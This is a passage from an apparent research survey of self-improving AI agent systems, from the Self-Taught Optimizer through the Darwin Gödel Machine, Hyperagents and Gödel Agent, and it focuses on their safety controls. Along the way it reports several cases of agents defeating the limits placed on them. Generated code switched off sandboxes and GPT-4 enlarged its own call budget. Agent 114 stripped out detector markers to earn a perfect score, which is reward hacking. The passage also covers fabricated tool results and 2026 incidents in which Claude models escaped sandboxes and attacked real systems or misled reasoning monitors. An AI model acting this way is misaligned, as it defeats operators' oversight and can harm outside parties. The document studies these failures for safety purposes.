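Each improver had a budget that capped the number of model calls, samples per call and uses of the scoring function. At first, Zelikman and colleagues wrote these limits into the seed improver's prompt. That prompt was part of the code that the loop rewrote, and later versions often left the limits out, supposedly to simplify the program.

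Selection made this worse. When the budget wasn't strictly enforced, most of the early programs still stayed within it, but those that exceeded it scored better, so the improver selected them. This could happen without any model aiming to escape the budget, because the score did not account for the limits and using more calls raised it.

Zelikman and colleagues moved the limits into the description of the scoring function, outside the code under revision. They worried that the model might then pay less attention to the limits. They also enforced the limits by giving each improver access to the model through a software object with a fixed allowance. In at least one proposal, GPT-4 wrote code to create a new object with a larger allowance.

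A limit written in editable text works only while every rewrite keeps it and every program obeys it. A limit enforced from outside, such as a quota on the server that hosts the model, holds regardless of the program's text. The software object is between the two because it counts calls but sits in the same process as the generated code, which can try to create another object. Whether the generated code can change or bypass a safeguard therefore matters more than where the safeguard's own code is stored.

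### Counting the programs that would leave the sandbox

In the sandbox experiment, Zelikman and colleagues put the on-off setting for isolation inside the improver's code and set it to on. They then had each model write 10,000 improvements of the seed improver, and searched the text of each one for a string that switches the setting off and for a Python command that executes text as code directly. They did not run any of these programs. In a second version, they added a comment beside the setting telling the model not to change it.

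| Share of programs flagged (95% interval) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 0.42% (0.31 to 0.57) | 0.12% (0.07 to 0.21) |
| With the warning | 0.46% (0.35 to 0.61) | 0.17% (0.11 to 0.27) |

The stronger model's code left the sandbox about three times as often as the weaker model's. Both rates rose slightly with the warning, but the increases could easily be chance. For GPT-4, the sample was large enough that the 95% interval for the difference rules out a reduction of much more than a third.

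Zelikman and colleagues read the models' explanations and found that they cited efficiency or similar reasons and mentioned nothing malicious. One proposal was to rank all the candidates outside the sandbox, where they would run faster, and then run only the best few inside it, by which point any damage would already have happened.

A text search flags a program even if the offending line would never run. Zelikman and colleagues counted these programs anyway, because they considered such a line bad practice. The search also misses any program that leaves the sandbox another way, such as by setting the switch through a variable. The true rate could therefore be higher or lower than 0.42%.

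The figure is also only the rate at which these programs were proposed. None were run or scored, so the experiment doesn't show whether the loop would have kept them. The budget case suggests that it would have if leaving the sandbox raised the score.

Even a rate this low matters in a loop that runs many programs. A Meta Agent Search of 30 rounds can execute up to 180 versions. If each had an independent 0.42% chance of switching off its sandbox, the chance that at least one did so would be

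1 − (1 − 0.0042)¹⁸⁰ ≈ 53%

Zelikman and colleagues point out that the models' methods were simple and easy to detect, and a static check for the same two strings would have rejected every flagged program. Removing the sandbox setting from the program is safer, though. If the process that launches the program also applies the sandbox, the program has no setting to turn off and would have to find a flaw in the sandbox itself.

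### Where things stand in 2026

The models in that experiment are long obsolete, and the best recent figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own Claude models. The tests covered more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and most of the tasks could be solved only by leaving the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

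The difference between GPT-4's 0.42% and Anthropic's 3.1% is not evidence that models have become seven times worse. GPT-4 could improve the program with the sandbox on, while in most of Anthropic's scenarios the model had to either break out or fail the task. Anthropic also counted what models did during a task, whereas Zelikman and colleagues counted strings in programs that never ran. Finally, Anthropic's figures concern a model's own actions, but in a design loop the model writes code that runs later, when the model may no longer be there to change course.

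The fall from 39% to 3.1% is a more useful comparison, but some of the improvement might not carry over to settings that the model takes to be real. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, which are the same underlying model according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), more often voiced suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. In separate audits, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts got a score that indicates awareness of a test affecting a choice, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The same post criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how that awareness changes behaviour, and nobody has published a figure for how much of the improvement might not carry over.

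Some evidence comes from outside simulated settings. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into a fictional company's machines and find hidden text. The prompts said there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. Opus 4.7 broke into a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target. A third model also attacked real systems, but stopped once it concluded they were real.

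In July, Anthropic classed these incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, since the models had been misinformed. In September, it added a fourth incident and revised that judgement, describing two faults in the models, biased reasoning about whether their surroundings were real and recklessness in pursuing the task. The evidence of biased reasoning is fairly strong for Mythos 5. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident, the model treated 1% of its tool results as signs of a real system. Fresh copies of the same model, shown those results without the preceding context, judged 79% of them to be real.

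These incidents don't give a rate comparable to the one from 2023 either. The July review found six offending runs among 141,006, or about 0.004%, a hundredth of GPT-4's rate. But the 141,006 were all the runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and many may have given it no reason to try. The models also had no sandbox setting to change, since the connection was already open. When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic designed that test around a failure it already knew about, and the task can't be completed within the permitted scope.

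As in the older experiment, the limit in these incidents was stated but not enforced. The prompt included the line "You have no internet access," but nothing blocked access. The line may even have done harm by giving the models a reason to treat real machines as simulated ones. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

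Stated limits can still help, and here recent models differ from the 2023 results. Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 incident with small changes. In the original version, the model went on to interact with the real company's systems about 69% of the time. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. The prompts in the actual incidents did not specify which systems were off limits. A clear prohibition can evidently work on a model that reads it, though these replays covered one model at selected moments. A prohibition written into a program under revision could also still be removed in the next rewrite.

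Enforced limits can fail too. In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a tested sandbox. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. Isolation doesn't help when the task requires a connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts a case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute in August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access.

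Operators can add monitors for such cases, but the model's reasoning can mislead some of them. Anthropic tested several kinds on the records of its three main incidents. Its live monitors, which block actions as they happen, caught this behaviour reliably. One set of monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because they relied on its reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was being harmed.

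## The Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that edit their own code

The Self-Taught Optimizer rewrote one short program and kept no earlier version. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built the Darwin Gödel Machine, which rewrites a whole coding agent, including its tools, prompts and control code, and keeps every version that still works. In a side experiment, one of its agents got a perfect score by disabling the test meant to measure it. Zhang and colleagues published the edit, so readers can see how it worked.

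### Tests in place of proof

The name refers to an older idea. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. It starts with axioms about its hardware, its own code, its environment and a utility function u, such as expected future reward. A built-in searcher then looks for a new program together with a proof that

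u(switch to the new program now) > u(keep the current one)

and makes the switch when it finds one. Keeping the current program includes continuing the search, so the proof also establishes that it isn't worth waiting for a better rewrite.

This control is very strict, but it covers only what u measures. If u assigned no value to keeping logs, the machine might prove that deleting its logs saves time, and then delete them. The machine must also ignore any improvement it can't prove, as Schmidhuber acknowledges. For an agent built on a language model, that would rule out almost every improvement. Nobody can derive from axioms whether a new search tool will help a particular model, and a testing tool that suits one setup may hinder the agent in another.

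Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with a measurement. Their system edits an agent, runs the new version on programming tasks and records the score. They call this self-improvement because editing an agent's code is itself a programming task, so they assume that an agent that gets better at programming will also get better at editing itself. Later work tested this assumption.

### One iteration

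The starting agent is deliberately simple. It runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has two tools, a shell for running commands and an editor that can only show or overwrite whole files.

Each iteration begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. An agent with score α (from 0 to 1) and n children that can still edit code gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

and its chance of selection is proportional to w. An agent that solves half of its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. After nine working children, its weight is down to 0.05, about the same as that of a childless agent that solves only 20% of its tasks. Even an agent that solves nothing keeps a small chance. Only agents with perfect scores are excluded.

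Next, a separate model, OpenAI's o1, looks for a weakness. In the SWE-bench runs it receives the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the parent's attempted solution, and the benchmark's private tests with their results. It proposes one improvement, written as a feature request. The parent doesn't receive the private tests, but o1 writes the parent's instructions, so details of the tests could reach the code through those instructions. Zhang and colleagues told o1 to avoid fixes that suit only one task. When they read the logs and edits, they found no hard-coded answers.

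The parent then carries out the request on its own codebase, as it would any other programming job, and the result is a new agent. To save money, the system tests each new agent in stages. The agent first attempts ten tasks to show that it can still edit code at all, and if it passes, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140. Even so, a full run of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

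To enter the archive, an agent must compile and still be able to edit a codebase, but it doesn't have to meet any safety condition. In the SWE-bench run, 51.3% of the new agents met both requirements. A low score doesn't keep an agent out, and two of the eventual winner's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

### What the agent cannot edit

An agent can change anything in its own repository, but not how the system selects parents or maintains the archive, and the foundation models stay frozen. *Hyperagents* (2026), which presents a successor that can edit its own improvement procedure, notes that the step that writes the feature requests is also fixed.

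Zhang and colleagues kept parent selection and archive upkeep fixed, which prevents an agent from promoting itself in the archive. They say they did this because their computing budget was limited, and they list making these parts editable as future work.

Other measures in the Darwin Gödel Machine were chosen for safety. Every agent runs in a sandbox with limited network access, every run has a time limit, the agents may modify only their own Python code, and the archive records each change. The shell tool's description also states that the agent has no internet access, though it can install packages from a mirror. The agent may rewrite that description because it is part of the agent's code, so the sandbox has to enforce the restriction.

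The system evaluated each edit automatically, without human approval. People monitored and reviewed the changes, which Sakana AI, the company where some of the researchers work, calls "human supervision" in its account, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*. The reviewers found no harmful behaviour in the main runs.

### The gap between 38% and 30.7%

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench tests whether an agent can fix reported problems in real Python projects, and Polyglot consists of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran three restricted versions of the system.

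| Version (% of tasks solved) | SWE-bench | Polyglot, 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full system | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| No archive; always edits the latest working version | 23.0 | 14.0 |
| Always edits the top scorer | 39.7 | 30.0 |

On the full Polyglot benchmark of 225 tasks, the best agent scored 30.7% and the starting agent 14.2%. This gain of 16.5 points is smaller than the 24-point gain on the 50 tasks used in the search.

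The extra gain more likely comes from the search than from those 50 tasks being easier than the rest, since the starting agent did equally well on both sets. Picking the top scorer favours lucky agents, as it does in Meta Agent Search. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate that if errors in the scores are independent, a loop that tries 99 useless changes will still accept about four of them as improvements. o1 also wrote its requests after reading failures on the search tasks, so the edits may suit those tasks better than others. The published scores can't separate these two effects.

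Even 30.7% is not a fully held-out score, because the 225 tasks include the 50. If the agent again solved 19 of those 50, it solved about 50 of the other 175, or just under 29%, which is still twice the starting agent's rate.

Three runs of the system on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. As Zhang and colleagues argue, this is evidence that the results are reproducible, but repeating the runs doesn't correct for the bias from choosing the best agent by its score on the search tasks.

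The Darwin Gödel Machine paper reports no score on the full SWE-bench benchmark. The 200 tasks it uses come from only three projects (Django, Sphinx and Astropy), and the 60 that screen each agent come from just the first two. One of the winning agent's edits contains a small fault that could go undetected in all 60 screening tasks. The edit makes the agent check its own solution and try again if it has changed only test files. It recognises a test file by its path, which must begin with `tests/` or `test_`, or end in `_test.py`. This works for Django and Sphinx, which keep their tests in a top-level `tests` folder, but the check counts Astropy's tests as ordinary source code because they are in folders inside the package.

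### Moving the agents to other tests and models

The best evidence of real improvement comes from tests that played no part in the search. The agent developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice the starting agent's 14.2% and nearly as much as the agent developed on Polyglot itself. The agent developed on Polyglot solved 24.5% of SWE-bench, a smaller gain over the starting agent's 20.0%. An agent developed only on Python exercises also did about as well in other languages as one developed on exercises in all of them.

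The evolved code also improved other models' scores on SWE-bench, but by different amounts. It raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23.0% to 33.0% and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done no better than its predecessor with the starting code, so the crude tools had probably limited it.

On Polyglot, where the search had used o3-mini to solve the tasks, the evolved code raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 32.0% to 33.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count this as generalisation too, but each gain is about three tasks out of 225 and could easily be chance. The edits seem to have helped o3-mini in particular, so anyone who changes the model under an evolved agent should retest it.

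### How much the self-editing adds

When the starting agent made every edit, the system gained 19 points on SWE-bench and 14 on Polyglot, compared with 30 and 24 for the full system. An editor that people wrote and that never changes therefore produced roughly 60% of the improvement. A SWE-bench run with this fixed editor cost about $10,000, less than half as much as the full system. An operator worried about agents editing agents could accept the smaller gain, but the comparison rests on little repetition, since Zhang and colleagues report the spread over several runs only for the full system on Polyglot.

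The other 40% doesn't quite prove that the agents became better editors. Chen and colleagues point out that a comparison with a frozen editor measures the value of letting the editor change over a whole run. The two runs soon work on different agents, some of which may be easier to improve than others. To isolate the editor's skill, a researcher would give an early and a late agent the same program to improve, on the same budget, and compare the results. Chen and colleagues found that only four of the 26 studies in their review that claimed a better improvement procedure had made this comparison.

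The archive made a larger difference. Without it, the Polyglot run ended at its initial score because each poor edit became the starting point for the next, as in the Self-Taught Optimizer. El and colleagues had found that Meta Agent Search did no better when the meta agent could read its whole archive. The Darwin Gödel Machine, by contrast, picks the agents it will modify from its archive, and it benefits from being able to return to an older one. An operator needs the same ability to undo a bad change.

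### The tool-hallucination experiment

Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as ordinary text, without making the call, when its prompt grew very long. In one log, it wrote that it had run six database tests and all had passed, though it had run none. According to Sakana AI, such invented logs then became part of the model's context, and it continued as if its code had passed the tests.

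Zhang and colleagues had the system try to correct this fault. They kept the SWE-bench setup but replaced the usual score with one for avoiding invented tool calls, and ran 150 iterations. They tested each agent on only three tasks because they reasoned that an agent that invented calls in one task would probably do so in the others.

The detector relied on special markers that the agent's code wrote into the record whenever a real tool call took place. The model could read this record, and when it invented a call, it tended to imitate the whole record, including the markers. The detector therefore searched the model's own text for markers and treated the call as fake if it found any.

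On each task, an agent could earn up to one point for having no detected fakes. If it had none, it could earn up to one more point for using tools in every call to the model. Its final score, from 0 to 2, was the average over the three tasks. Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agents and told them not to change the markers.

Agent 96 scored 1.67. Its ancestors had first improved the logging so that the program could detect fake tool calls, then tried several remedies, such as deleting the text of a call when no tool had run. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a partial solution that did not involve reward hacking.

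Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two edits. It had replaced the lines that wrote the markers with code that recorded each tool's name, input and result under new labels, a change described in a code comment as "structured format instead of text markers". The new record held the same information without the markers, so the model had none to copy and the detector had none to find, but the underlying fault remained.

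The edit does not show whether the model meant to cheat, since a programmer who knew nothing about the detector might have made the same change for tidiness. But the agent had instructions to leave the markers alone, and the evaluator gave it full marks regardless of motive, so anyone choosing an agent by score would have chosen this one.

Agent 96's solution is also less clearly legitimate than its description suggests. Deleting a fake call keeps the model from later treating it as real, but may also remove the text that the detector searches. The score could then rise even if the model fabricates calls as often as before.

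Zhang and colleagues report that reward hacking was more frequent when the agents could read the detector's code, but they give no rates. Hiding the code made it harder for the agents to work out how to cheat, but they could still edit the file that contained the markers. The Self-Taught Optimizer's budget limits were also in an editable file at first. A more robust detector would collect its own evidence. For example, every agent has to send its requests to a model outside the sandbox, so a program there could record which replies contained real tool calls.

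### What the lineage revealed, and when

Sakana AI credits the lineage with exposing the cheat. The archive stores each agent as a set of changes to its parent, so a reviewer tracing the source of agent 114's score had to read only two edits from a run of 150 iterations. Longer histories are also manageable, as the edits behind the SWE-bench winner take up about fourteen pages of the paper's appendix. A reviewer can also start at the step where a score jumped.

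Someone still has to decide to inspect an agent. A perfect score after two edits stands out, but an agent that had reached a score of 1.8 by cheating after twenty edits would have attracted less attention.

The lineage also had no effect at the time of the edit. The system tested agent 114, gave it the top score and stored it with the others because it could still edit code. (Later experiments reuse this archive code to study what happens when unsafe programs stay in the archive.) Sakana AI concedes that preventing such attempts needs more work.

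This attempt would have been easy to block because the rule against changing the markers was explicit. A static check in the outer loop could have rejected any edit that removed them, but it would have missed an agent that left the markers in place and stripped them out before the model read them. As a broader remedy, Zhang and colleagues suggest a part of the system that can evaluate and halt the rest, and that the agents can't modify.

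The lineage also records only how agents' code was edited, not how the agents behaved. The outer loop stores the edits, so an agent can't alter them afterwards. But the agent's own code writes the log of each run, and the model supplies much of the text, which is how one log came to contain six tests that never ran. When the log and the edits disagree, an auditor has more reason to trust the edits.

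### The Huxley and Mendel machines

Later systems kept this loop but changed how it makes choices. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that agents that program better are also better parents. When they reran the Darwin Gödel Machine with newer models, an agent's own score correlated only weakly with the best score among its descendants (0.29 on SWE-bench and 0.38 on Polyglot).

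Their system therefore judges a parent by its whole family:

family score = tasks passed by the agent and all its descendants / all tasks they attempted

Suppose one agent passes 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants pass 20 of 80. Another agent passes 10 of 20, and its descendants pass 60 of 80. The Darwin machine would give the first agent the higher performance score. The Huxley machine would usually choose the second, because it combines each agent's results with its descendants', which gives family scores of 32% and 70%. It adds some randomness so that it also explores families with few results. The Huxley machine also tests agents one task at a time and can stop spending money on an agent that keeps failing.

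The family score predicted later success much better, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.63, but the final agents were only slightly better. From the same starting point, the Huxley machine reached 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The Polyglot result was about as close. The clearer benefit was in computing time, as the Huxley machine used 517 processor-hours on SWE-bench and the Darwin machine used 1,231.

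This rule could make reward hacking harder to contain. If descendants inherit an edit that exploits the evaluator, their inflated scores all count in favour of the ancestor that introduced it, and the search returns to that family more often. Wang and colleagues do not test for this. They write in their ethics statement that they ran everything in a full sandbox, and they report no safety measurements in the main text.

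*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) relies less on test scores. A model compares pairs of agents without access to any benchmark tasks or results, and these comparisons help determine which branches to extend. This reduces testing, but it favors code that merely looks good to the model.

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) keeps the Huxley machine's way of choosing parents but changes the evidence used for each edit. The Darwin machine bases each edit on one failure, while the Mendel machine can also compare an agent's attempts at two tasks, or attempts at the same task by agents from two lineages. It tests agents more often on tasks that another agent has already failed, which makes such comparisons possible.

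With a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, and 200 task evaluations, the Mendel machine raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley machine reached 77.9%. On SWE-bench, both started at 68.3%, well above the Darwin machine's best result from 2025. The Mendel machine reached 78.3% and the Huxley machine 73.3%. Liu and colleagues then tested the Polyglot agents on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, where the starting agent scored 16.7%. The Mendel agent scored 26.7%, but the Huxley agent scored 13.3%, despite its gain of 27 points on Polyglot. Liu and colleagues caution that their budget allowed few independent runs.

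Learning across lineages also complicates the audit trail. When an agent learns from the logs of an agent in another lineage, the system records the new agent only in the lineage of the agent that was edited. Undesirable behavior could still spread between lineages even though no source code passes directly between them, and a reviewer who traced the new agent's ancestors would not find its source. To close this gap, the archive would have to record every agent whose logs contributed to an edit.

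Liu and colleagues ran their agents in containers with no network access and read-only access to the host's files. They state that they did not do a dedicated safety audit of the evolved agents.

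## Hyperagents: rewriting the procedure that makes improvements

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at its tasks also gets better at editing its own code. This makes sense only when the tasks are programming. An agent that learned to write better poems would gain no skill at editing its code. *Hyperagents* therefore presents a successor that can also rewrite the procedure it uses to make improvements.

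### One program, two agents

A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which solves the tasks, and a meta agent, which edits the program, including its own code. The Darwin machine used a fixed step with a hand-written prompt to decide what to improve next. In a hyperagent, the meta agent makes that decision and can change the method it uses.

The first hyperagent is minimal. Its task agent sends the input to a model once and returns the reply. Its meta agent has a shell and a file editor, and its only instruction is to modify any part of the codebase. It also receives the location of earlier results and the number of iterations left.

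1. The outer loop draws parents from the archive. It uses the Darwin machine's rule, except that the standard for a high score now moves with the average of the top three agents.
2. The parent's meta agent reads what it wants from the archive and produces a modified copy of the whole program.
3. The outer loop runs the copy's task agent on a few training tasks, and on the rest if it does well enough.
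4. If the copy compiles, the outer loop adds it to the archive with its score.

The score in step 3 measures only the task agent. Changes to the meta agent have the widest consequences, but they usually show up one generation later, when the copy becomes a parent. A hyperagent with a good task agent and a broken meta agent can therefore rank near the top. It can also stay there, because only children that compile reduce a parent's weight, and this parent has none that compile.

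### What stays out of reach

| Part | Who controls it | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools, memory, logging, control flow | The hyperagent | |
| Evaluator and task data | The team | The meta agent sees training results but no test tasks |
| Archive | The outer loop | The meta agent can read all of it |
| Parent selection | The outer loop | One side experiment opened it |
| Foundation model | The team | |
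| Sandbox | The team | A container with a restricted workspace and no general network access |
| Compute | The team sets the number of iterations, time limits and memory limits | The hyperagent decides how many model calls to make within an iteration |

The cap on iterations only loosely limits compute. The team points out that a hyperagent could run an entire evolutionary search inside one iteration, as long as it finished before the timeout.

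In the side experiment, the search began with random parent selection, and the newest hyperagent in the archive always supplied the selection rule. In all five runs, the hyperagents soon replaced random choice with versions of a classic rule that adds a bonus to an agent's score for having few children. The final agents averaged 0.491 across two kinds of task, compared with 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for the team's hand-written rule. None of these differences is statistically significant, so there is no evidence yet that keeping parent selection fixed reduces performance.

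Letting the newest agent decide which agents will have descendants carries a risk, because it is one of the candidates. The rules the team published look like ordinary search heuristics, but one includes a recency bonus, which probably favours new agents such as the one that wrote it.

### Results in three domains

Although nobody had designed the system for programming, it did about as well as the Darwin machine on the Polyglot programming exercises. Its score on the full benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, while the Darwin machine started higher and reached 30.7%.

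The team then ran it on two other kinds of task at once. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a machine-learning conference accepted a paper. In robotics, it writes a reward function, the formula that scores a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while the robot learns. The training task was to walk forward, and the held-out test was to raise the torso as high as possible. The team ran each method five times, with 100 iterations per run.

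| Median test score (95% interval) | Paper review | Robotics |
|---|---|---|
| First hyperagent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |
| First meta agent makes every edit | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) |
| No archive | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.560) | 0.116 (0.0 to 0.348) |
| Darwin machine, unchanged | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.510) | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.090) |
| Darwin machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570 to 0.650) | 0.348 (0.305 to 0.385) |
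| Existing hand-made solution | 0.630 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0.0 to 0.710 in paper review overstates how much the agents improved at judging papers. The first agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, as the team acknowledges. One intermediate agent accepted 99% of papers and was right 49% of the time, so about 50 of the 71 points require no judgement of papers.

In robotics, the hand-made reward function rewards the robot for height, which leads it to stand tall. The full system's reward functions almost always led it to jump, which requires lowering its torso first. The agents had trained only on walking, so jumping was a new discovery.

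The row for the first meta agent overstates the benefit of an editable improvement procedure, because that meta agent had only a one-line instruction. When people wrote a diagnosis step for these domains and kept it fixed, the adapted Darwin machine came close to the system with the editable procedure, and the difference was not statistically significant. The editable procedure mainly saved the team from writing a new procedure for each domain.

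### Do better procedures carry over?

The team took hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots and set them to work on something new, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. For a meta agent M and a starting task agent A, they measured

imp@k = max f(A′) − f(A), over the k task agents A′ that M generates from A and its descendants

They set k to 50, kept M frozen throughout, and chose the agent that did best on validation problems before testing it. They could also carry over only one half of a hyperagent by filtering the stored edits.

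| Carried over from earlier runs | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither half | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

This is close to the comparison that Chen and colleagues recommended for the Darwin machine, in which an early and a late editor improve the same program, and the result is clear. Agents from the hand-adapted Darwin machine showed almost no such gain. The gain is less impressive than it looks, for two reasons. The starting grader again scored zero because of its format, while random guessing among the four possible grades would be right about a quarter of the time. The team also matched the number of iterations but not the computing each one used.

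Some of the evolved meta agents built tools to log scores across generations, and others built tools to keep notes in a file. One agent noted that generation 55 had been too harsh on papers and that a later change had "over-corrected". Such notes help a reviewer understand why an agent made an edit, but they also influence the next edit, so the reviewer has to check them along with the code.

There is less evidence that the gains keep compounding. When the transferred hyperagents kept editing themselves for 200 iterations, they reached 0.640, while a search from the first hyperagent reached 0.610. This difference could be due to chance. The team says it has not shown self-accelerating improvement, and that progress levelled off within a few hundred iterations.

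A frozen meta agent reached 0.630 after 50 iterations, almost the same as the 0.640 reached after 200 iterations of further self-editing. The paper does not make this comparison, but it is the most useful one for control. The evidence comes from a single new domain, but it suggests that most of the benefit doesn't require a procedure that keeps changing. An operator could let the improvement procedure evolve in one project, have someone read the result, and freeze it for the next.

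### Gödel Agent changes itself while it runs

An earlier system had already made its improvement procedure editable, with far less around it. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Gödel Agent*, wrote the update as

πₜ₊₁, Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(πₜ, Iₜ, rₜ, g)

where π is the code that solves the task, I is the code that makes improvements, r is the latest score and g is a goal stated in words. I appears on both sides because it rewrites itself. The agent can inspect its own code, test its current solver, change either part, or call its improvement function again. The goal prompt grants it "unrestricted access to modify logic, run code, and manipulate the environment".

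It makes these changes by monkey patching, which means replacing parts of a program in memory while the program runs. A patch can be as short as this:

```python
def solver(agent, task):
    return agent.ask(task + " Check each step.")

agent_module.solver = solver
```

After the last line, every call to `agent_module.solver` runs the new function, but the file on disk still contains the old one, so someone who audits the file will not see the new function.

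Reversing the patch is also difficult. Another part of the program may have saved its own reference to the old function, so both versions run side by side. Objects that the new function created stay in memory after the old one is restored, and may change how the old one behaves. A stored revision avoids most of these problems, because the operator can discard the process and start the previous version in a new process. It also lets a static check or a person reject the code before it runs. A running agent can have both advantages only if something outside it records each patch and saves the state of the process beforehand.

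*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes changes to an agent's code and prompts as easier to reverse than changes to a model's weights. That is true of code in an archive, but in Gödel Agent, reversal depends on the agent undoing its own changes. Its prompt suggests restoring the original state if a bug persists, but the algorithm doesn't force it to.

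Yin and colleagues ran 100 trials on maths problems. Performance dropped temporarily in 92% of them, and 14% finished worse than they started. Another 4% ended unexpectedly, typically because the agent had broken the code it needed for further improvement. An outside archive would have prevented at least some of these losses by letting an operator return to the first version or the best one so far.

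With the solver restricted to GPT-3.5, Gödel Agent scored 64.2% in maths, 11 points above Meta Agent Search's published result, and was ahead by 1.5 points or less on the other three tests. Without restrictions, it scored 90.6% in maths. Yin and colleagues found that this was mainly because the agent had started calling stronger models, such as GPT-4o. The prompt allowed this, but the score no longer measured how good a design the agent had found for a given model. The same freedom helped on a number puzzle, where the agent gave up on prompting after six failed attempts and wrote an ordinary search program that solved every case. Both changes raised the score, so someone would have to know the purpose of the test to tell which one was welcome.

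### The case for a part the agent cannot change

Suppose a system is allowed to edit its own evaluator, and it proposes replacing the score f with a score f′ that gives everything full marks. The change is excellent according to f′ and harmless according to f, because the agent's answers stay the same. To reject it, the operator needs a third test that the system can't alter. If the system can alter that test too, the same problem returns, so some part has to be fixed.

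*Hyperagents* accepts that every real system has such a boundary, even if it consists only of the hardware and the objective. The paper keeps the evaluator outside the boundary to improve safety, prevent gaming and keep runs comparable. Yet its plans for future work would open the evaluation protocol to modification, then the execution environment and eventually the hardware.

One follow-up has already changed which parts of the system can be edited. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses a "hyper agent" that edits both itself and a task agent, which designs optimisation algorithms. The editable project files include the training logic and the evaluation protocol. Unless scoring uses a separate copy of the protocol, an agent in such a system could improve its result by changing the test.

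Zhang and colleagues suggested a protected part that can evaluate the rest of the system and halt it. To do both, it would need to hold the scoring code, the test questions and their answers in a process the agent can't write to. It would need to launch the agent, hold the passwords and quotas, and stop every process the agent starts. It would also need to store earlier versions to return to, and to keep its own record of which code ran and which calls that code made, because a hyperagent can edit its own logging. The stopping rule can't depend on the score alone, or the protected part would never halt an agent that cheats successfully.

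Such a part keeps an agent from changing its grade, promoting itself, erasing its history or extending its time. It also ensures that every generation is evaluated by the same standard. This protects the measurement from the agent, but does not correct a measurement that was wrong from the start.

The answers must also be hidden from the agents being evaluated. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno (2026) discovered that the containers for the programming exercises left the hidden tests and reference solutions in the version history, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 found and used them. The evaluator worked as written and gave the copied answers full marks. The *Hyperagents* team confirmed the fault and the repair. Its published programming runs used older models, which may never have searched the history.

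Roesner and Kohno also showed that someone who controls only the benchmark, including its tests, can steer a hyperagent towards writing insecure code. Later evolution on clean tasks, which did not penalise insecure code, did not remove this tendency. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) points out more generally that benchmark gains by Gödel Agent and the Darwin machine do not by themselves establish safety, or improvement on anything outside the benchmark.

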